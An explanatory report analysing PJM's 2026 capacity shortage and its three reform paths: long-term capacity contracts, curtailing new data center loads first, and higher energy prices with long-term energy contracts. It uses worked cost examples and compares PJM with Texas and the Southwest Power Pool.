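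The table compares the price cap with several estimates of what a new plant needs. Lahvis and colleagues collected the estimates from PJM and the Brattle Group, a consultancy.

| Measure for 2028/2029 | Dollars per MW-day |
|---|---|
| Price cap | about 325 |
| Brattle, after energy earnings, lower estimates | under 200 to just over 350 |
| Brattle, after energy earnings, higher estimates | nearly 400 to over 500 |
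| PJM, gas turbine, before energy earnings | 663 |
| PJM, combined-cycle plant, before energy earnings | 813 |
| Brattle, price an investor would want in this one auction | 633 to 3,040 |

PJM's two figures are far above the cap, but they overstate the gap because a plant also earns money by selling energy. Brattle's first two rows are a fairer comparison. Some plants could cover their costs under the cap on Brattle's lower estimates, but none could on its higher ones. Andrew Levitt, a specialist in wholesale power policy, took the more pessimistic view in Energy-Storage.news' *'The urgency is real'*, saying that "basically no new resources are in the money" on wholesale revenues.

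The last row shows why investors want longer commitments. In that scenario, a developer builds at today's high costs but expects cheaper plants to set the price in later years. The auction guarantees a price for only one year, so the developer would want to recover much of the extra cost in that year. A 10- or 15-year contract would spread that cost over a longer period, so the price in any one year could be much lower.

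Most developers have no such contract. According to the market monitor, the market funded 96.3% of the capacity that had cleared the auctions for 2025/2026 through 2027/2028 but was not yet operating. The owners of those projects depend mainly on prices that could fall if data center demand is lower than expected, too many rivals build, or governments intervene.

### The credibility trap

PJM's diagnosis centers on the risk of government action. PJM argues that high capacity prices are the right response to a shortage because they give investors a reason to build. But many customers have no protection from those prices, so their bills rise almost at once, while new plants take years to build. Politicians then come under pressure to hold prices down. That pressure makes investors stop counting on high prices in the future, so they hold off on investing, the shortage continues and prices stay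 high. PJM calls this loop the credibility trap.

Recent events in New Jersey and Pennsylvania fit the first part of the loop well. The auction price increased ninefold for 2025/2026, and average electricity bills in New Jersey rose 17% to 20% in 2025, partly as a result. A complaint to FERC by Pennsylvania's governor led to the price cap, which FERC extended eight days before PJM published the paper.

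PJM contributed to this too by proposing both the cap and the extension. In the passage Utility Dive quotes, PJM lists emergency backstop procurements among the interventions that make investors nervous, and in May it was designing one on its board's orders. PJM may have had good reasons for each step, but an investor trying to predict what the next auction will pay has to allow for PJM's decisions as well as governors'.

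PJM traces the trap to a lack of hedges, which in this case are contracts that fix the price of capacity years in advance. PJM had designed the market assuming that these contracts would protect most customers from sudden jumps in the auction price, but no one consistently arranged them. New Jersey's default electricity service, for example, protected households against swings in energy prices but generally did little to protect them against swings in capacity prices.

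Suppose a New Jersey supplier needs 1,000 MW of capacity. The auction price there was $53.31 per megawatt-day for 2024/2025 and $333.69 for 2027/2028. If the supplier buys everything at auction, its yearly cost rises from $19.5 million to $121.8 million. If it had instead signed a long-term contract for 800 MW at $150, a price invented for this example, and bought the rest at auction, its cost would rise from $47.7 million to $68.2 million. A new plant that sold its capacity in the second auction would still receive $333.69, so the incentive to build would remain, while customers would see a much smaller increase.

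The same example shows why suppliers didn't hedge. In 2024/2025 the contract would have cost the supplier an extra $28 million, and a rival without one could have charged less. PJM acknowledges that buying at the auction price was rational while supply was plentiful. Latitude Media's *Is PJM too big to function* reports the concern that a long shortage can leave even hedged retailers with large costs, because their contracts may no longer match what customers use, and that this can set off the same political reaction.

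The trap probably doesn't explain much of the shortage so far. PJM writes in the same paper that even if every market and regulatory process had worked flawlessly, the speed of data center growth and the slow response of supply "guaranteed a severe physical mismatch". PJM's rerun of the December auction without the cap also bought only about 800 MW more. The trap is a more persuasive explanation of why the shortage might last, since investment in a plant for 2031 depends on the prices investors now expect in the 2030s. But delays in permits or turbine orders would still make a plant late, whatever prices investors expect.

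Lahvis and colleagues accept that frequent interventions make the market less certain for developers, but they are more sympathetic to the politicians. If permits and equipment prevent new plants from responding quickly, capping the price can be a reasonable way to keep customers from paying more for very little new supply. They also note that a price high enough to attract a new plant raises payments to all the old ones. NRDC estimated that only 7% of a projected $163 billion in capacity payments through 2033 would go to new supply. Hedging would soften the effect on bills, but much of the money would still go to existing plants.

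People in the industry disagree about the diagnosis, largely according to their interests. Constellation's *Root Causes of PJM's Resource Adequacy Challenges* (2026) lists causes similar to PJM's, including longer construction times, uncertain revenue and unprecedented political sensitivity to prices. Constellation owns power plants and gains from high prices. Joseph Bowring, the market monitor, told Latitude Media that PJM was wrong to blame market design and that the real problem was the surge in new data center load. Pennsylvania's consumer advocate agrees with him.

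### Kiesling's critique

In *An attempt to remedy the consequences of a distortionary policy*, published on Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling praises PJM for admitting how badly its assumptions now fit and accepts its description of the credibility trap. But she thinks PJM has not traced the problem back far enough. She objects to the first step of its argument, which treats customers' failure to respond to prices as a basic feature of electricity.

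Kiesling argues that regulators and market operators helped create that feature. Flat retail rates hide the wholesale price from customers, and other rules make it hard for companies to pool small customers and sell their combined flexibility. Demand then appears unable to respond. Combined with capped energy prices, this produces the missing money, and the capacity market becomes a second distortion that compensates for the first. She made the same case in a 2009 book.

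Kiesling also criticizes the capacity market. She argues that customers want reliable power rather than a reserve margin, so PJM's demand curve is its guess at preferences they never get to express. She also draws on work by Ke Xin Zuo, Joshua Macey and Jacob Mays on the penalties for plants that fail in an emergency. High penalties can bankrupt owners when a storm knocks out many plants at once, while low penalties give owners a reason to promise more than they can deliver. Market operators respond with ever more elaborate ratings of how much each plant is worth, but the ratings lag behind changes in the mix of plants.

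She would let customers face prices that vary with conditions and choose how much reliability to pay for. Data centers that can shift their computing to another time or place might accept less reliable service for a lower price. Regulators would also set milestones for shrinking the capacity market as forward contracts came closer to covering the reserve the grid needs.

Kiesling's account explains why PJM needed a capacity market better than it explains why that market fell short in 2025. Flat rates and capped energy prices existed throughout the years of surplus, but then data centers began arriving faster than anyone could build power plants. Still, if enough customers had cut their use at peak times, PJM would have needed less capacity and prices would have risen less.

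PJM partly agrees with Kiesling. Graf told members that the two features of electricity "may be changing" and suggested discussing higher energy prices that would encourage data centers to be flexible. Perkins Coie notes that data centers could respond by moving work, running their own generators or discharging batteries. Households respond weakly to prices. Felder and El Atieh (2026), in *Revisiting Root Causes and Their Implications*, a presentation for Pennsylvania's consumer advocate, say this is because electricity is essential and has few immediate substitutes. If they are right, variable prices would reduce household demand less than Kiesling hopes and could hurt people who need air conditioning during a heat wave.

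States would have to make many of the changes she wants, since they control retail rates. PJM has more control over the future of the capacity market. Its option that relies most on energy prices would also shrink that market but keep it as a backstop.

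## May 2026: the paper's option of cutting power to new large loads first

PJM labels the white paper's three options Path A, Path B and Path C. Paths A and C, which rely on long-term contracts and higher energy prices, aim to get enough power plants built. Path B, "Differential Reliability", is a plan for managing a shortage. In a passage that Utility Dive (2026) quotes, PJM assumes that the investment needed to restore its target level of reliability will either come late, which would make Path B "a bridge solution", or "not happen at all". Until that investment comes, PJM cannot serve everyone to the 1-in-10 standard, so someone has to decide which customers get less reliable service.

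The interim measure might have to last a long time. According to Lahvis and colleagues, PJM projects that the capacity shortfall could grow from 6.8 GW in the July 2026 auction to 50–60 GW within a decade.

### Rationing by default

PJM argues that its region already rations power in an emergency but has never chosen how. Lahvis and colleagues explain that when utilities switch off substations and local lines as a last resort, the cuts follow the physics and engineering of the grid. A household may lose power while the next street keeps it because that street shares a line with a hospital. Perkins Coie, summarizing PJM's reasoning, writes that without deliberate rules, who loses power will depend on emergency protocols, the layout of local networks and physics.

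The existing method is less arbitrary than it sounds, because utilities also rotate outages when they can. But rotation suits a rare emergency better than a shortage that could last years.

PJM also notes that some customers already receive less reliable service than their neighbors. Local utilities offer interruptible rates and curtailable contracts, and demand response works in a similar way. PJM acknowledges that providing different levels of reliability across the transmission system would be new and would involve far more load.

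Another difference is that a factory on an interruptible rate chose it, usually for a lower bill. Under Path B, a new data center would get less reliable service whether or not it agreed, unless it brought its own supply. In exchange, it would be connected to the grid before there is enough capacity to serve it.

### Three ways to divide a shortage

Connect and Manage, which PJM's board had already ordered, is the version of Path B that PJM considers ready for use. PJM does not formally recommend the option, but Graf told members that new large loads without new supply "should face interruption before legacy customers who built and paid for the shared system".

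PJM's other two versions go further. One would let states choose higher or lower reliability for their own customers. Camacho describes the principle as putting a price on priority, so that states or customers that pay for less new supply could face more cuts. Suppose a state whose share of the capacity requirement is 20,000 MW decided to buy 5% less. At the December 2025 auction price of $333.44 per megawatt-day, its customers would save about $122 million a year, but they would lose power before customers in neighboring states.

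PJM could probably carry out cuts by state more easily than cuts by type of customer, since it already assigns emergency cuts to zones. Some utility zones cross state lines, though, which would complicate the cuts. PJM would also have to enforce the order of cuts strictly, because a state that could buy less capacity and still keep its power in a shortage would be free riding on its neighbors.

The remaining version would sort customers into classes with different levels of reliability. In a passage quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Nation's Largest Grid Operator Warns Drastic Measures Required*, PJM gives the example of protecting homes and other established customers while cutting "unbacked new large load additions" first. Connect and Manage is a simple, two-class form of this. A fuller system would have to rank the customers in between, such as old factories, new factories and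 data centers with only some of their own supply.

Graf suggests that the ranking could depend on who needs reliability most or who caused the scarcity, but these criteria can conflict. A new hospital adds to demand just as a new data center of the same size does, but few people would cut its power first. An old data center with a full set of backup generators did nothing recently to cause the shortage, yet it may need the grid less than almost any other customer.

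Graf describes Connect and Manage as already underway, while reliability tiers by state or class would require FERC, state commissions and legislatures to act together over several years. Connect and Manage also depends on states, however. PJM can tell a zone how many megawatts to cut, but Lahvis and colleagues note that it has no way to ensure the cut falls on particular retail customers, so states have to arrange that.

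PJM tentatively plans to spend 2027 to 2030 "piloting Path B differentiation frameworks for large new load." The start date makes sense because the first delivery year for which PJM failed to buy enough capacity begins in June 2027. The end date is harder to reconcile with PJM's forecast that the imbalance will last about a decade. Either the pilot would have to lead to something longer, or one of the other paths would have to work fairly quickly.

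### A hypothetical shortage

This example uses invented, round numbers. On a hot evening, customers want 150,000 MW and PJM is 3,000 MW short. New large loads without their own supply account for 10,000 MW of the demand. PJM has already used its other emergency measures and has to cut customers off. For simplicity, the whole region is equally short, so it doesn't matter where PJM makes the cuts.

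| Customers | Cut if everyone shares equally | Cut if new loads go first |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customers (140,000 MW) | 2,800 MW (2%) | None |
| New large loads without supply (10,000 MW) | 200 MW (2%) | 3,000 MW (30%) |
| One 200 MW data center among the new loads | 4 MW on average | 60 MW |

To cut household power use by 2%, a utility turns off whole neighborhoods in rotation, because it cannot reduce each home's supply by 2%. About one home in 50 is without power at any moment. If the shortage lasts four hours and each outage lasts one hour, about 8% of homes lose power during the shortage. If the utility cuts power to new large loads first, no homes lose power.

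The data center's share of the cut is 15 times larger under the priority rule. It could keep running if it had enough backup generation. Replacing 60 MW for four hours would cost about $68,000 in fuel at $284 per megawatt-hour, the diesel cost PJM used in 2025. A data center without backup would have to shut down 30% of its load or move the work elsewhere.

Cutting power to new large loads first would fully protect households only if the shortage were no larger than those loads' demand. In a 12,000 MW shortage, the new loads would lose all their power and existing customers would still have to give up 2,000 MW, or 1.4% of their demand, compared with 8% under equal sharing.

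In many smaller shortages, however, households would gain nothing immediately, because demand response already protects them. PJM set a record peak of 168,158 MW on July 2, 2026, and Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, reports PJM's estimate that 5,000 to 6,000 MW of demand response helped to meet it. That much, if available, could cover the whole 3,000 MW in the example without cutting off anyone who had not volunteered. Under Connect and Manage, PJM would cut the data centers before using demand response, so they would lose the 3,000 MW even when no household was about to lose power. The immediate benefit would go to the customers PJM pays to reduce demand. Households would benefit from having demand response still in reserve if the shortage got worse.

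PJM's board expected data centers to run on backup generators during curtailments, and an incident on July 22 suggests that many have them. Nearly 3,900 MW of data centers switched to their own generators without warning after a routine disturbance on the transmission system, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). This was more than the entire cut in the example and the largest such transfer in PJM's history. Such transfers have affected voltage and frequency well beyond PJM's borders, so a curtailment would have to take load off the grid in a controlled way. The sudden switch also doesn't show how many hours the generators could run, or whether their air permits would allow it.

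According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*, the plan PJM filed in August would also have limited cuts to the megawatts needed and let local utilities and states choose which customers to cut.

### Is it fair to cut newcomers first?

Graf justifies the order of curtailment by what customers have contributed. Existing customers paid for the shared system over many years, while new loads that bring no supply are, in his words, "borrowing reliability they haven't yet been able to help provide". A data center that brings its own power plant leaves everyone else about as well off as before, but one that doesn't makes a shortage more likely for people who had no say in its arrival.

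The claim about who paid is weaker than it looks. Customers paid for the transmission lines and, before retail competition, for many of the power plants. But by Graf's own account, private investors, not ratepayers, backed the plants built under the capacity market. Customers who bought capacity from those plants were paying for one year's availability at a time, so a payment in 2015 did not give them a claim on power in 2028. Protection under the rule also would not depend on how much each customer had contributed. A family that moved to Ohio last month would have the same protection as one that has paid bills there for 40 years.

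New data centers would also pay for capacity under the May version of Connect and Manage. At the December auction price, a 200 MW site would owe about $22.5 million a year, the same as an older site of equal size.

PJM defended the charge in a June 1 letter to the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities. PJM (2026) argued that these customers would have service "very close to firm" and that, if they did not pay, households could end up subsidizing them further. The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2026) had argued that PJM should not buy capacity for curtailable load, because that load does not receive firm service in a shortage and buying capacity for it spreads the cost across everyone. Lorig Charkoudian (2026), a Maryland state delegate writing for a caucus of environmental legislators, agreed with the Board and wanted these loads to buy only energy and stay out of the auction until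 there was enough new capacity to support them.

Capacity payments exist to secure power on the few days a year when new loads might be curtailed. PJM is right that a data center might use the grid normally on all other days, but that is a poor reason to charge it the full price. The regulator's argument is also incomplete, because in the example the new loads still receive 7,000 MW during the shortage, and some plant has to be available to supply it. By that measure, they get 70% of the service and arguably owe about 70% of the charge. In July, PJM's board moved partway toward New Jersey's position by proposing to leave some future loads out of the auction.

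Older data centers are the hardest case for the argument that new large loads should lose power first because they contribute to the shortage. Suppose two identical 200 MW sites stand on the same road, one opened in 2024 and the other in 2028, neither with its own supply. Each adds 200 MW to what PJM must serve at the peak, and closing either would relieve the shortage equally. Yet the newer site would lose power first. Its owner would have to spend more on backup or new supply to match its neighbor's service, which would give the older site's owner a lasting competitive advantage.

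A better reason for using the date is that the newer company knows the terms before it builds. It can choose another region, buy batteries, contract for a power plant or accept the risk. The older company invested expecting ordinary service, and changing the terms afterwards would be unfair in a different way. This defense depends on the newcomer having a real choice. Turbines are sold out for years, so "bring your own supply" may mean a long wait, though buying batteries or paying other customers to use less might be possible sooner.

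Another argument for curtailing new large loads first is efficiency, which does not depend on what anyone paid in the past. Lahvis and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Yury Dvorkin and Abraham Silverman, which found that connecting new loads without guaranteeing them firm service would cost the region $15 to $16 billion a year less than requiring firm service for all of them. If data centers can cut their use more cheaply than households can, it makes sense to ask them to cut first. But an old data center may be able to do so as cheaply as a new one. Efficiency therefore supports a rule that is based on flexibility and pays those who provide it more than it supports a rule based on age.

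There is a fairly strong case for treating large loads that bring supply differently from those that do not. The case for exempting older large loads rests mainly on what their owners expected when they invested. Federal law applies a separate test, undue discrimination, which FERC considered when it ruled on PJM's plan in October.

### Texas and the Southwest Power Pool

Modo Energy's *PJM lays out three potential paths to remake the capacity market* (2026) compares Path B to Senate Bill 6, which Texas passed in 2025. The Texas law also treats newcomers differently, since it applies to customers of 75 MW or more that connect after the end of 2025. These customers must have equipment that lets utilities curtail them when the grid operator is ordering forced outages. Connect and Manage would curtail new large loads much earlier, before PJM called on paid demand response.

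Texas could adopt such a rule more easily than PJM. Its grid operator, ERCOT, works within one state and serves about 90% of the state's load, so a single legislature could set the rule. PJM would need cooperation from 13 states, the District of Columbia and FERC. Texas also has no capacity market, so a data center there cannot complain that it pays full price for capacity and then loses power first.

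The phrase "connect and manage" also has a history in Texas, where ERCOT lets power plants connect without waiting for every grid upgrade if they accept that it will reduce their output when lines are full. GridLab's *The Texas Flex* (2026) examines how Texas is adapting this approach to large loads and argues that the state still needs to build more transmission. The risks differ because a wind farm loses some sales when ERCOT curtails it, while a data center without backup has to stop working.

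The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, has an approach closer to PJM's. In January 2026 FERC accepted SPP's process for studying large loads of 50 MW or more, according to Wright & Talisman's *The HILLs Have Ayes* (2026). In early June FERC approved a temporary transmission service called Conditional High Impact Large Load Service, or CHILLS. Utility Dive explains that SPP normally requires transmission customers to have enough generation to serve their load, but that generation often needs grid upgrades that take years. CHILLS lets a large load use whatever transmission is available in the meantime.

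The customer agrees to curtailment during grid emergencies or, in the terms quoted by Energy Central, "other unforeseen conditions". Certrec's *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service* describes the service as a temporary option for customers whose own generation or grid upgrades are unfinished.

CHILLS avoids some of the objections to PJM's version. A data center in SPP requests the service knowing it is less than firm, whereas PJM would assign the lower priority to any new large load without supply. SPP also limits the arrangement to seven years, during which the customer is supposed to secure firm service. Under Connect and Manage, a data center would remain among the first to be curtailed until it had new capacity to match its load, however long that took.

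## May 2026: the paper's other options, long-term contracts and higher energy prices

Paths A and C would both give investors income they can count on for longer than a year. Path A would do this through long-term capacity contracts, and Path C through higher energy prices and long-term energy contracts.

### Path A: contracts for capacity

Path A, which PJM calls "Stabilized Markets", would keep the capacity market and a common reliability standard, but load-serving entities would have to cover the vast majority of their demand with long-term commitments before each auction. The auction would set a price only for the rest. In a shortage, that price could rise very high and give investors a reason to build, while most customers kept paying prices fixed years earlier. Politicians would then have less reason to cap the auction price, which is how PJM hopes to escape the credibility trap.

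In the decentralized version, suppliers would arrange their own contracts and prove to PJM before each auction that they had enough. Modo Energy compares Path A to the system California uses. In the centralized version, PJM would run a multi-year capacity market and buy on behalf of all suppliers. Graf mentions a tiered design, in which PJM might buy some capacity for many years ahead and some for only a few. The centralized version would come close to making PJM a permanent buyer of long-term contracts, a role its board did not want.

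Suppose two suppliers each need 1,000 MW of capacity. The hedged supplier has a ten-year contract for 900 MW at a hypothetical $300 per megawatt-day and buys the remaining 100 MW at auction. The unhedged supplier buys all 1,000 MW at auction. The table shows what each would pay in a year at three recent PJM auction prices.

| Auction price per MW-day | Unhedged supplier | Hedged supplier |
|---|---|---|
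| $269.92 (2025/2026) | $98.5 million | $108.4 million |
| $529.80 (2027/2028, rerun without the cap) | $193.4 million | $117.9 million |
| $28.92 (2024/2025) | $10.6 million | $99.6 million |

If the price rises from $269.92 to $529.80, the unhedged supplier's cost almost doubles, while the hedged supplier's rises by 9%. But if the data center boom ends and the price drops to $28.92, the hedged supplier's customers pay $89 million a year more than the unhedged supplier's customers for as long as the contract lasts.

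The last row shows the main drawback of Path A. Today, when prices collapse, power plant owners lose money and customers benefit. Under long-term contracts, customers would carry much of that risk and lose the freedom to buy less or switch to something cheaper. Lahvis and colleagues want data centers to carry the risk instead, since data centers are the reason the region needs new plants. They also point out that construction costs and market prices are unusually high now, so this is an expensive time to sign. They would add a limited amount of long-term contracting to the existing market rather than cover nearly all demand with it.

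Retail competition makes the decentralized version harder. A hedged supplier could lose customers to a competitor that signed its contracts after prices fell, and would still have to pay for capacity it no longer needed. Requiring everyone to hedge would not solve this, because suppliers would still sign at different times and prices. Central buying would solve it by spreading the cost over all customers. But PJM would then have to decide how much to buy, and a forecast that overstated data center growth could leave customers paying for unneeded capacity for a decade or more.

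Graf acknowledges that PJM would have to deal with market power, the ability of large sellers to push up prices. If every supplier needed a contract by a fixed date during a shortage, plant owners could hold out for higher prices. He therefore wants a transition long enough for suppliers to get fair terms.

Suppliers might also struggle to find anyone to trade with. Shell warned PJM's board in September 2023 that the forward markets used for long-term hedging had lost significant liquidity, according to a presentation by Toller Energy (2026) on behalf of Base Power. Toller Energy says constant litigation over auction results had led sellers of hedges to charge more for the risk. PJM was also still revising its load forecasts and its ratings of each resource. A ten-year capacity contract is hard to price if PJM may change how much capacity a plant counts for. Mandatory hedging would add buyers,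 but it would not make the rules more stable.

States could require their own suppliers to sign contracts without waiting for PJM. Lahvis and colleagues suggest this for New Jersey but warn of the legal risk, because a federal court struck down the state's last attempt to contract for new plants.

Path A might also let PJM hold its auction later, because long-term contracts would give developers the early commitment that the three-year lead time was meant to provide. Lahvis and colleagues describe proposals for a "prompt" auction, held a year or less before delivery, when forecasts are more accurate. PJM is open to reviewing the timing but has warned against returning to a market like the one it had before 2007, which gave developers too little reason to build.

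Path A more directly addresses the problem of financing a plant on a one-year price. It would do little about the wait for turbines and permits, although a developer with a signed contract can order a turbine with more confidence.

### Path C: higher energy prices

Path C, "Energy Market Transition", would address the missing-money problem directly. PJM would gradually let energy prices rise until they reflected the true cost of a grid emergency, so plants would earn more of their income by running when the grid needed them most. PJM argues, in a passage quoted by Utility Dive, that a well-functioning energy market could make the capacity market "largely redundant".

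A higher price ceiling would let a new gas turbine cover its costs in fewer hours of emergency prices. The turbine needs about $242,000 per megawatt in its first year. If it costs $100 per megawatt-hour to run and earns nothing outside emergencies, it would need roughly 67 hours a year at the present ceiling of about $3,700 per megawatt-hour, or roughly 24 hours at $10,000, a level the paper considers.

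PJM plans for shortages on only 0.1 days per year, so prices would have to rise well before anyone lost power. Reserve markets, which pay plants to stand ready, can raise prices that early. When reserves run low, the price of energy rises too, because a plant that sells energy gives up the payment for standing ready. PJM (2025) argued that its reserve markets mainly guard against the sudden failure of a large plant and would no longer be enough as the mix of resources changes. Graf says PJM has not meaningfully updated its price signals in nearly 20 years.

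Long-term energy contracts would protect customers from the higher prices. If energy costs $10,000 per megawatt-hour for ten hours, a supplier that needs 1,000 MW pays $100 million without a contract, but about $10.5 million if it has a contract for 900 MW at $60 per megawatt-hour. Such contracts include power purchase agreements, which fix a price for a plant's output, and tolling deals, in which the buyer pays for the right to use the plant.

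PJM considers energy contracts easier to finance than capacity contracts. A megawatt-hour is a standard commodity with established markets, while the value of capacity depends on ratings and auction rules that PJM can change. This is a real advantage, but the energy price ceiling is also a rule that can change. After one expensive winter, politicians could press FERC to lower it, and plants that had counted on $10,000 per megawatt-hour would face the credibility trap again.

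PJM also says total costs would not rise. In a passage quoted by Lahvis and colleagues, it describes capacity as "a high, flat 'insurance premium'" that customers now pay every day. Under Path C they would pay a smaller premium, plus high energy prices when the grid was under stress. This works in principle because PJM subtracts a turbine's expected energy earnings when it sets the maximum capacity price. During a shortage, though, the auction price could stay at its temporary cap even as energy prices rose. Customers might pay more for energy for several years before they paid less for capacity.

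The market monitor objects that moving revenue between markets does not change the economics of connecting large data centers without new generation, and he thinks customers could still face high costs. He is right that Path C would not by itself get plants built any faster. But it could give data centers a reason to use less power when supply is tightest, which a flat capacity charge does not.

Energy-Storage.news compares Path C to the "energy-only" market in Texas, where plants earn no capacity payments. Perkins Coie notes that PJM rejects the "energy-only" label. PJM would keep a capacity market as a backstop for plants that could not recover their costs from energy, and it would require suppliers to hold long-term energy contracts. How much the two systems would differ depends on the size of the backstop, which PJM has not settled.

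Energy-Storage.news also describes an arrangement in which existing customers are hedged against high prices and new large loads are not. Data centers could then drive up spot prices without raising household bills. New large loads would bear the higher costs, much as they would be curtailed first under Path B, and it would be just as hard to decide which customers count as new.

Graf calls Path C "a decade-long directional commitment, not a solution for 2027 or 2028". PJM would have to reform the reserve and energy markets before it could safely shrink the capacity market, because a plant that lost its capacity income too early might close. Suppliers would need time to sign contracts before prices rose. Lahvis and colleagues would try other options first, since such a large change is risky and states would have fewer ways to influence it.

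### Would data centers respond to higher prices?

PJM argues for Path C partly on the grounds that data centers are more flexible than other customers. PJM writes in the white paper's section "The Hyperscale Paradigm Shift" that data centers can move their computing, use their own generators and batteries, or install controls that cut demand by 10% to 30% within seconds (quoted in Royal, 2026, *PJM Just Cited the Compute Heat Rate in Their Landmark Market Reform Proposal*).

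A cut of that size, applied to the roughly 30,000 MW of data center growth that PJM's board expected by 2030, would reduce demand by 3,000 to 9,000 MW. The shortfall in the July 2026 auction was 6,831 MW. But holding the cut for a whole evening, rather than just responding within seconds, may require far more batteries or a lot of postponed work.

PJM judges that stopping work at today's price ceiling is "generally unattractive for most AI workloads". To estimate what price would make stopping worthwhile, it uses the compute heat rate, which Hans Royal developed. New Project Media's *Hans Royal's Compute Heat Rate illustrates what a megawatt is worth* (2026) defines the measure as the highest electricity price at which an AI workload stays economic after other costs and a required profit margin. Royal works at Schneider Electric but publishes this research independently, and he has an interest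 in seeing the measure adopted.

For example, suppose a computing job uses 1 MWh and earns $5,000. If its other costs are $3,000 and the operator requires a $500 margin, its compute heat rate is $1,500 per MWh. If electricity costs more than that, the operator should stop the job. The next table applies this rule to Royal's estimates from early 2026. Inference means running a trained model to answer users' requests.

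| Workload | Compute heat rate per MWh | Stops at $3,700? | Stops at $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic AI tasks and contracted business jobs | $800–1,270 | Yes | Yes |
| Mid-tier inference | about $8,120 | No | Yes |
| Inference with the most advanced models | about $53,650 | No | No |

PJM concluded that at $10,000 the basic tasks would become worth stopping, mid-tier inference would be close to that point, and the most advanced models would keep running. On these figures, however, the basic tasks should already stop at today's ceiling, and even at the $1,000 to $1,900 that PJM has proposed to pay for a new type of reserve. Raising the ceiling to $10,000 would add only the mid-tier work to what stops.

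It may still be true that "most" workloads would keep running if basic tasks are a small enough share of the load. But then PJM needs to know how many megawatts fall into each tier, and the average it cites, about $6,300, cannot show that. A data center could have that average with a lot of work that costs little to postpone, or with hardly any.

Royal's own accounts also conflict. In *Demand-Side Data Center Dispatch Revolution*, Royal (2026) gives the same range of $800 to $1,270 for basic tasks, but then writes that no data center workload would stop at prices of $1,000 to $2,000, because even the cheapest are profitable well above that level.

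The estimates have also changed a lot. Royal's preview, *The Compute Heat Rate*, gave a range of roughly $250 to well over $3,000. When Royal announced the full research, he gave an average of about $3,270, roughly half the figure PJM later used. That average is below the present ceiling, so it would have made a much weaker case for raising it. In June 2026 Royal calculated $156,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, $263,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $955,000 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Some of this reflects real changes in what AI companies charge, and Royal accepts that the measure would fall if those prices did, but a market rule that lasts for years would still need a steadier measure.

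The measure has a more serious flaw as a predictor of how operators would respond to a few hours of high prices. It includes the cost of chips, which an operator has already paid for and can't recover by pausing a job. In the example above, if $2,500 of the $3,000 in other costs had gone on equipment, the operator would lose money by stopping at $1,500, and stopping wouldn't make sense until the price reached about $4,500. For work that can wait, the measure can instead overstate the price at which an operator would pause. If nobody minds a training run finishing four hours late, the operator loses little revenue by pausing it and might do so at a price far below its compute heat rate.

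In *Bits-to-Watts*, Billimoria and Byers (2026) used cloud computing prices to independently estimate the short-run willingness to pay for electricity across more than 75 types of rented computing. The estimates varied widely by region, time and service reliability. This supports PJM's idea that data centers would respond in stages as prices rose, though it does not confirm Royal's particular thresholds.

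### What flexibility has shown so far

Many data centers could not cut their power use in stages even if prices gave them a reason to. Royal's *The Flexibility Illusion* explains that colocation companies rent space to other firms and often guarantee power at least 99.99% of the time. They don't know which of their tenants' computing jobs are worth little, so they can't choose which to stop. Large cloud companies that run their own computing can choose, but they may offer to cut only a small part of it. If a 500 MW data center agrees to cut 50 MW, the grid still has 450 MW of new demand that won't respond. Royal is more cautious in this work than in his articles about PJM's paper.

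*Shift or curtail?* (2026) distinguishes between three types of flexibility, which are moving work to a later hour, moving it to another site, and drawing less from the grid while on-site generation takes over. Postponed work adds to demand later, which could be a problem if the shortage lasts all day. Moving work to another site in PJM may not help if the whole region is short. On-site generation lets expensive chips keep running, but the operator has to buy fuel and comply with air permits.

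*Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) cites recent field evidence that data centers can effectively limit their power use when a utility asks them to. PJM's argument for Path C, however, depends on a response to price, not to a request. According to the pricing paper, people who buy computing don't see grid conditions and have no incentive to use less when power is short. The paper proposes computing prices that rise with stress on the grid, so that customers could choose to postpone their work.

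The sudden switch to backup generators on July 22 was a reaction to a grid disturbance, so it also provides no evidence about what operators would do for money.

Studies of the potential benefits are much more optimistic. Lahvis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Norris, which estimated that existing grids could connect 76 GW of new load if it gave up an average of 0.25% of its yearly power use. For one data center, that equals shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. Lahvis and colleagues apply the 76 GW to PJM, but it is probably a national figure, since it is almost half of PJM's expected 2026 summer peak.

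Such benefits depend on nearly everyone taking part. Latitude Media's *Is data center flexibility a regulatory fiction?* reports on modeling of 20 GW of new data centers in PJM. If all of them agreed to be flexible, existing customers would pay an extra $396 million a year. That would rise to $5.48 billion if 10% (2 GW) refused, assuming the shortfall pushed the capacity market into scarcity pricing. The increase is so large because capacity prices climb steeply once supply runs short. Some data centers would use less power if energy prices were higher, but on this evidence PJM could not count on enough of them doing so.

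### How the paths fit together

PJM treats the three paths as compatible. Long-term contracts are central to Path A, and Path C would rely on them to protect customers. Graf considers Path B's order of curtailment necessary in any case, and argues that better energy and reserve markets would reduce costs under all three paths.

| Path | Main mechanism | Period in the white paper | Graf's estimate |
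|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long-term capacity contracts | 2026–2029 | 2–4 years |
| B | Order of curtailment | 2027–2030 (pilot) | Partly near-term, partly long-term |
| C | Higher energy prices and long-term energy contracts | Market reforms from 2028 | About a decade |

Lahvis and colleagues give another reason to combine Path B with energy reforms. Data centers that PJM can curtail in an emergency still use power the rest of the year, so they make supply tight more often and raise average energy prices for everyone, even if they never cause a blackout.

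Other combinations would be awkward. If suppliers signed ten-year capacity contracts in 2028 and PJM then shrank the capacity market, their customers would pay to avoid swings in capacity prices that no longer mattered much, and would still be exposed to higher energy prices. Graf asks whether capacity or energy should be the main long-term hedge, and the region would have to decide that before requiring anyone to sign a contract. Paths B and C could also conflict. If PJM ordered data centers off the grid early in a shortage, demand would fall, and energy prices might never reach the level at which the data centers would have cut back voluntarily.

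A few reforms would be useful on any path. PJM wants to go ahead with its reserve market changes now and to consider separate capacity auctions for different seasons. Its auctions give each resource one rating for the whole year, though some resources perform much better in summer than in winter. Analysis Group, a consultancy PJM hired, concluded that the benefits of seasonal auctions would substantially outweigh the costs.

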